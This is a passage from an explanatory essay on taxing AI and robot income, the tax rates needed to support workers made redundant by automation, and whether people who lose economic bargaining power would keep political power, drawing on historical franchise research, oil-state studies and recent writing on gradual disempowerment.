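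| Policy | Revenue from capital, as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No special tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue earned in the country | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 48% |

Foreigners end up owning so much because the AI company spends its fees on buying the country's firms. The taxes slow this by leaving the company less to spend. The result depends on assuming that the company can spend its fees only on assets in the country. If it took all the money home as goods instead, it would own none of the country's capital, but output would be roughly 30% lower.

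The taxes can also reduce output, which settles at about four fifths of its untaxed level if the AI company responds by offering less capable services. Even then, revenue keeps rising as the rate of the levy goes up to 40%. The company can't avoid the levy by moving its servers abroad, because the levy applies to what it earns in the country. But it can move its profits abroad on paper, which in the simulation can cut the government's revenue from 7.6% of output to 5.3%.

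Wossnig also tests a yearly wealth tax in a version of the model that has no licence fee and allows for owners hiding assets and moving them abroad. A 2% tax lowers the Gini coefficient for household wealth from 0.63 to about 0.15, and higher rates don't lower it further. An income tax that pays for a basic income leaves it at 0.58. The wealth tax has such a large effect partly because the state takes its share in company stock at full book value, with no fall in share prices. Where AI companies are foreign-owned, the wealth tax can't capture any of the income from the AI models.

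The ranking of taxes follows largely from Wossnig's assumption that the lasting profit comes from a deductible fee paid abroad. If competition from free models eliminated the fee, an AI levy would lose most of its base, though Wossnig finds that this competition would also keep the country's capital in domestic hands. If AI companies gained more power over prices, the fee could double to a quarter of output. But at the model's main setting, even taking the whole fee would raise only 13% of output, less than the 16% needed to support half of all workers. A country that imports its AI would therefore also have to tax its own owners and consumers.

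### When the revenue would be enough

The hardest case is when all income comes from capital. If all 60 workers in the earlier economy, which produced 100 before AI, lose their jobs, benefits at 70% of their old wages cost 42. The government spends another 25 on everything else, about the percentage of GDP that American governments now collect in tax. Replacing worn-out machines takes 30% of output, and the government can tax only what is left. The table shows the tax rate it would need on owners' income, depending on how much output has grown and how much of that income it can tax.

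| Output | Owners' income after replacing machines | Tax rate if the government reaches all of it | Tax rate if half is out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130 | 91 | 74% | Impossible |
| 260 | 182 | 37% | 74% |
| 520 | 364 | 18% | 37% |

At 18%, the tax would be lower than Britain's present 25% corporation tax, though it would have to fall on the normal return as well as on rent. Owners whose machines earned 20% a year would keep more than 16% and could go on accumulating. At 74%, they would keep about 5%. If their machines earned only 5%, they would keep little more than 1% and would probably stop investing. Owners who receive rent will put up with high rates, which makes those rates easier to sustain.

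These rates fall as output grows only because benefits and other spending stay fixed. If the government raised both in step with output, the required rate would be 74% in every row. Under full automation, the government could therefore fund a decent minimum at moderate tax rates, but it would need very high rates to keep citizens' share of income where it was.

The half that a government can't reach might belong to foreign companies, or to residents who had moved it abroad. The United States could reach most of its AI companies' profits by taxing the companies and their shareholders at home. Britain would need to tax what foreign companies earn there, which would risk American tariffs, and it would need agreements to stop those companies from booking the profits elsewhere.

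Revenue would also have to arrive in time. Mass layoffs could come while output was still near 130, when the required tax rates are highest. A government could borrow until the economy had grown, but lenders would want evidence that it could tax the owners later. The government would be in a much stronger position if it already had a broad consumption tax, which the US federal government lacks, and a public fund that had bought shares before the layoffs began.

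## Would people without bargaining power get a share?

One objection accepts that governments could tax the owners of machines to support people without wages, but doubts that they would be willing to do it year after year. Workers have been able to put pressure on governments because they could strike and because the state needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Economic redundancy would make strikes pointless and shrink the taxes people pay, so benefits might not last once workers lost that power.

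### Why the rich shared the vote

In the nineteenth century, rich minorities in much of Europe gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. British taxes then rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) attributes the decision to fear of revolution. The vote let the poor set taxes themselves. The rich could have offered them payments instead, but the poor had no reason to believe that the payments would continue once the danger had passed.

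Suppose, for example, that poor people earn 50 a year each, and that the highest tax the rich can't dodge would bring them up to 70. A revolution would destroy a lot of capital but leave the poor with 65 a year. They can threaten one only in some years, such as during a slump. If those years make up half of the total and the rich pay only then, the poor average 60, so they do better to revolt. Votes would bring them 70 every year, which prevents the revolt. But if the poor are so well organised that they can threaten revolt nine years in ten, the payments average 68 and the rich can keep power to themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state without extending the franchise, while Britain and France extended it. (They later corrected a formal result about when the rich choose each course,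 and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the correction. The arithmetic here doesn't depend on it.)

The historical evidence for the theory is fairly good. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first big reform bill in the British parliament in 1831, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, found that a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75% higher odds of a suffrage reform in neighbouring countries between 1820 and 1938. They also estimate that without the Swing Riots, a rural English uprising of 1830, reformers would not have won the Commons majority that passed the 1832 act. Roger Congleton, whom they quote, objects that governments passed these reforms under existing constitutional rules, and that many large demonstrations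 achieved nothing. Politicians who fear revolution can still follow constitutional rules, but the failed demonstrations do suggest that protest works only where other conditions already favour reform.

The theory doesn't require the poor to have jobs. Their power comes from being able to seize the country's capital, and automation would give them more reason to try, because in the model revolution is more tempting in a more unequal society, and robots would keep working for whoever captured them. The theory does require that a revolt could succeed. If machines replaced police officers and soldiers, there might never be a year when the poor could threaten revolution. In the example they would then get no payments, and if they were redundant they would also lose most of the 50.

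### When the state stops needing people

According to Trammell and Patel, Ben Garfinkel argued in 2021 that AI would take away the masses' political power along with their economic power. Industrial work had given economic power to large numbers of people who could easily organise. Without that power, the rich could refuse people's demands with less fear, because nobody could hurt them by striking. The rich would also lose more by agreeing, since a majority living on benefits would probably want far more redistribution than a majority living on wages.

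The rich would also get less in return for their taxes. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, describes how democracy and capitalism supported each other in the twentieth century. Employers benefited from public spending on schools and health care because it gave them trained, healthy workers. He expects AI companies that hire only a small part of the labour force to resist paying for these programmes.

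States have needed people as well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this need may have done more than elections to keep governments responsive. A government that wants an educated workforce and a motivated army has reason to build schools and extend rights. It also has to treat its soldiers, police and their families reasonably well, because they might overthrow it or let someone else do so. Individual officers can refuse orders. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken these restraints, and could do so even if every AI system obeyed its owners.

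Kulveit and colleagues also warn that redistribution could make the problem worse. If most people lived on government payments funded by AI profits, they would lose their influence as taxpayers, and the state would gain power over them because it could threaten their income. An official could more easily stop a critic's payment if it were discretionary than if everyone received the same flat amount, but the government could still change the rules for everyone.

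In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power. AI that replaced all labour would remove the first reason. Governments, for example, fund schools partly because educated people pay more tax, and that return would disappear. Parents might still want human teachers, but someone would have to pay for them. Drago and Laine add that a country that paid its people a basic income might fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI.

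Owners could have an incentive to neglect people without having a reason to harm them, and in a very rich economy supporting everyone might cost them little. *The Intelligence Curse* replies that neither greed nor competition between countries has a natural stopping point, and that people should worry about any arrangement in which they have no power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different doubt, that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass layoffs could cause unrest that interrupts this progress, although that is less likely if the state can already stop protests before they spread.

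### States that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their revenue from sources other than their people's work. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* estimates that oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's state revenue and 30% of Norway's. Political scientists call countries that depend heavily on such income rentier states. Many of them treat their people badly, which is the "resource curse" the title alludes to.

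Researchers disagree about whether oil holds back democracy. In 2011 Haber and Menaldo examined data going back to 1800 and found no such effect. Andersen and Ross's *The Big Oil Change* (2014) used the same data and found that the effect began around 1980. From then on, authoritarian countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and oil hindered democracy only after rulers had the money.

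This is a problem for proposals that the state own AI companies or tax them heavily, since a government living on AI profits would resemble the oil states after 1980. However, leaving the profits with the companies would give citizens no income. Andersen and Ross studied dictatorships that failed to become democracies, so their result is weak evidence about whether an established democracy would break down.

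Norway is the best-known democracy that got rich from oil. In 2025 its public fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, points out that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, reliable courts and a critical press. The same essay cites research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

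But Norway has never tested the extreme case, in which a government can do without its taxpayers, because about 70% of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil. Britain would also be some way from that point in the OBR's scenario where the wage share halves, since wages would still provide about a quarter of government revenue at the OBR's tax rates.

Oil states without democracy also differ greatly from one another. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each had one long-serving ruler and resource income of a little above $8,000 per person a year. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Oman's rulers had faced an organised movement to overthrow them, and used public services to win over its supporters. Across many countries, Eibl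 and Hertog found that secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in oil states that had faced such a movement than in those that had not, over the 15 years after it began. Separatist movements had no such effect, and neither did rebellions in countries without oil, where governments had less money to spend on both soldiers and schools.

Eibl and Hertog's findings suggest that rulers don't always neglect people whose work they don't need. But the people of Oman got schools and hospitals because some of them threatened the regime, and they didn't get the vote. Drago and Laine expect governments with advanced AI to detect opposition movements early and defeat them with cheap drones. They also doubt that welfare won by threats would last, but Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes tend to survive because cutting them gives opponents a cause to unite around.

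*Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) concludes that distributing a large part of oil wealth can prevent conflict, that distributing a small part can trigger it, and that direct payments to people prevent it best. If the same holds for AI, a token payment to redundant workers could do very little to keep the peace and may be worse than no payment.

### Pensioners and other people without work to withhold

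Rich democracies already give large sums to people employers don't need. Pensioners can't strike, yet Italy spends a large share of its GDP on them. In Britain, Ansell's proposal to tax working pensioners more caused an outcry.

Votes alone don't seem to explain who gets help from American social programmes. The programmes reduce poverty far more among elderly people than among children, who can't vote. But they do nearly as much for disabled adults as for elderly people, though disabled adults are a much smaller group of voters. They do far less for working-age adults with neither a disability nor dependants, who can also vote.

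Ideas about who deserves support probably explain part of the difference. Pensioners paid in while they worked, and most people don't blame anyone for being disabled. Voters also expect to grow old, so a 40-year-old who votes to protect pensions is protecting her own. Redundant workers would start in the group that the American system treats worst. They might gain sympathy as layoffs spread and more voters feared for their own jobs, but the first to lose their jobs would have to wait for that.

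Pensioners are also a limited test of whether votes can replace economic power. They vote alongside a working majority whose taxes the state needs, and that majority gives rich and powerful people a reason to respect elections. If Garfinkel is right, pensioners' votes count partly because other people work. No rich democracy has had an electorate in which hardly anyone works.

### Would elections be enough?

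Trammell and Patel think that, while democracy lasts, the shift from wages to capital should make redistribution easier. A surgeon might work less if her income were heavily taxed, but taxing the income from a surgical robot wouldn't reduce the work it does. High taxes could still discourage people from investing in robots. They also think voters see inherited fortunes as less fair than earned ones, so a government could tax inheritances heavily without suggesting that it might take anything else it liked.

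The moral argument against inherited wealth would be weaker at the start of an automated economy, when it is most needed. The first owners would include founders who built the AI companies, and many voters would think these founders had earned their money. Resentment of heirs would grow over the following generations, but by then the heirs might have far more political influence.

Boix is cautiously optimistic about rich countries because politicians who want to win elections have to respond if AI harms enough voters. He counts 69 democracies that collapsed between 1800 and 2007. Half had an income per person below $2,500, and none was above $10,000. But rich democracies needed their workers during that period, so his count can't show what would happen if they didn't. It also stops in 2007, and *The Intelligence Curse* notes that 2024 was the nineteenth year in a row of declining freedom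 worldwide.

Re-equilibration also works only if politicians answer to voters more than to donors. In the United States, the richest 0.01% of households gave between 10% and 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012. They gave about as much as trade unions in the 1980s and four times as much by 2012. Boix worries that the owners of AI could use their growing income to drown out the majority and keep out competitors.

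Boix argues that owners who can easily move their wealth abroad are also more willing to accept democracy, because they have little to lose from elections. AI should make wealth more mobile, and he counts this in democracy's favour. But that mobility would also keep the money out of voters' reach, so elections could continue without bringing people any income.

National elections would help even less in countries that import their AI. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that if AI comes to dominate economic life, countries without their own frontier AI will have "vanishingly little" leverage over countries that have it. Their citizens could vote for redistribution, but the foreign owners wouldn't need their votes or their work.

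### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel point out that many people could keep the power to destroy production after they are no longer needed for it. They mention the worry that AI could let ever more people make biological weapons. A worker who threatened to release a virus unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year would have bargaining power. Trammell and Patel don't recommend this. They want societies to work out a safer arrangement in which everyone has enough power to demand a say but not enough to cause a catastrophe. They compare this to people going to the gym once work stopped keeping them fit.

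A strike is in some ways a much better weapon than sabotage. It hurts the employer, ends when the two sides agree, and needs the support of many workers. A single angry person could threaten to release a virus, which would endanger other poor people as well as the rich and give the government a good reason to watch everybody closely. A legal power to stop production would be safer, such as Trammell and Ho's extreme form of universal basic capital, in which each citizen could shut down some of the machines. The owners or the state would have to agree to it first, and they would have most reason to agree while they still needed people.

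Weapons have shifted this balance before. *The Intelligence Curse* describes research by MacInnes and colleagues on the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could afford bronze weapons and chariots. That elite dominated the battlefield and society. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. AI weapons could spread power if they were cheap drones that anyone could buy, or concentrate it if they depended on the largest data centres. Trammell and Patel accept that a ruling elite with a robot army could suppress revolts much more easily.

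### What voters want and what politicians offer

The American public does not yet favour a large cash welfare state for people who lose their jobs to AI. In the poll that Bruenig cites, by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, Americans preferred job creation to income support by about three to one. The poll also found that 49% favoured a special tax on those who profit from AI to pay for such programmes.

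Voters' support for cash payments might grow as the prospect of finding work fades. Dynan and colleagues report a survey that asked about a future where robots do almost every job, and in it public jobs led monthly payments by a much smaller margin. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different questions.

A preference for jobs could also affect bargaining power. A government that employed millions of people would need many of them if they cared for the sick or taught children better than machines could. If machines could do the work equally well, the government could dismiss these workers and lose only their votes. The workers might still be easier to organise than people who received payments at home.

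The American proposals come mainly from the left. Greg Casar's token tax would pay for jobs, which matches what most people told Blue Rose they wanted, while Bernie Sanders's public fund would pay dividends. In Britain, Darren Jones wants the country to share in the rewards of AI. These are proposals and speeches, and the programmes that already exist, such as Alaska's dividend and American unemployment insurance, are older and mostly smaller.

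The editor who reissued Bruenig's essay in September 2026 agreed that governments know how to support people without work, but added that "whether or not we will do so is another matter entirely". That is a fair criticism of the welfare-state view, because Bruenig shows that the policies work where governments adopt them but assumes that voters will still be able to make governments adopt them.

### Before or after the leverage goes

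Workers have not lost their bargaining power yet. American employees still receive about half of the country's income, and the federal government depends heavily on taxing their pay. But with unemployment low, most voters have little reason to demand protection from something that hasn't happened to them. They will probably demand it most strongly after layoffs have spread, when their power has already begun to shrink. The Strategist's *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI* (2025) argues that governments are complacent or politically paralysed and should start work on new social contracts before the disruption arrives.

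Norway and pensions both support acting early, since Norway's institutions were in place before the oil money came and pensioners earned their claims while they were working. But early victories can be reversed, as they were in France. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, after a revolution. The following year new restrictions took the vote away from 2.8 million men, and in 1851 Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that nobody can take the vote away from the poor once they have it, because doing so is difficult after political parties have formed, though they acknowledge that coups happen.

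Shares that people hold in their own names would be harder to take away than cash benefits. A government can erode a cash benefit without passing any law, by not raising it as prices or output rise. To take back shares, it would have to confiscate them openly. Trammell and Patel favour spreading ownership of capital partly for this reason, since they think power depends on ownership as well as income. Shareholders would still depend on courts to enforce their rights, though, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have seized property before.

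Drago and Laine would rather prevent the loss of bargaining power by developing technology that keeps people economically useful. Trammell and Patel think trying to do this permanently is hopeless. But if such technology kept employers dependent on workers for just ten more years, voters would have two or three more national elections in which to win shares, a public fund or a guaranteed income while companies and the state still needed them.
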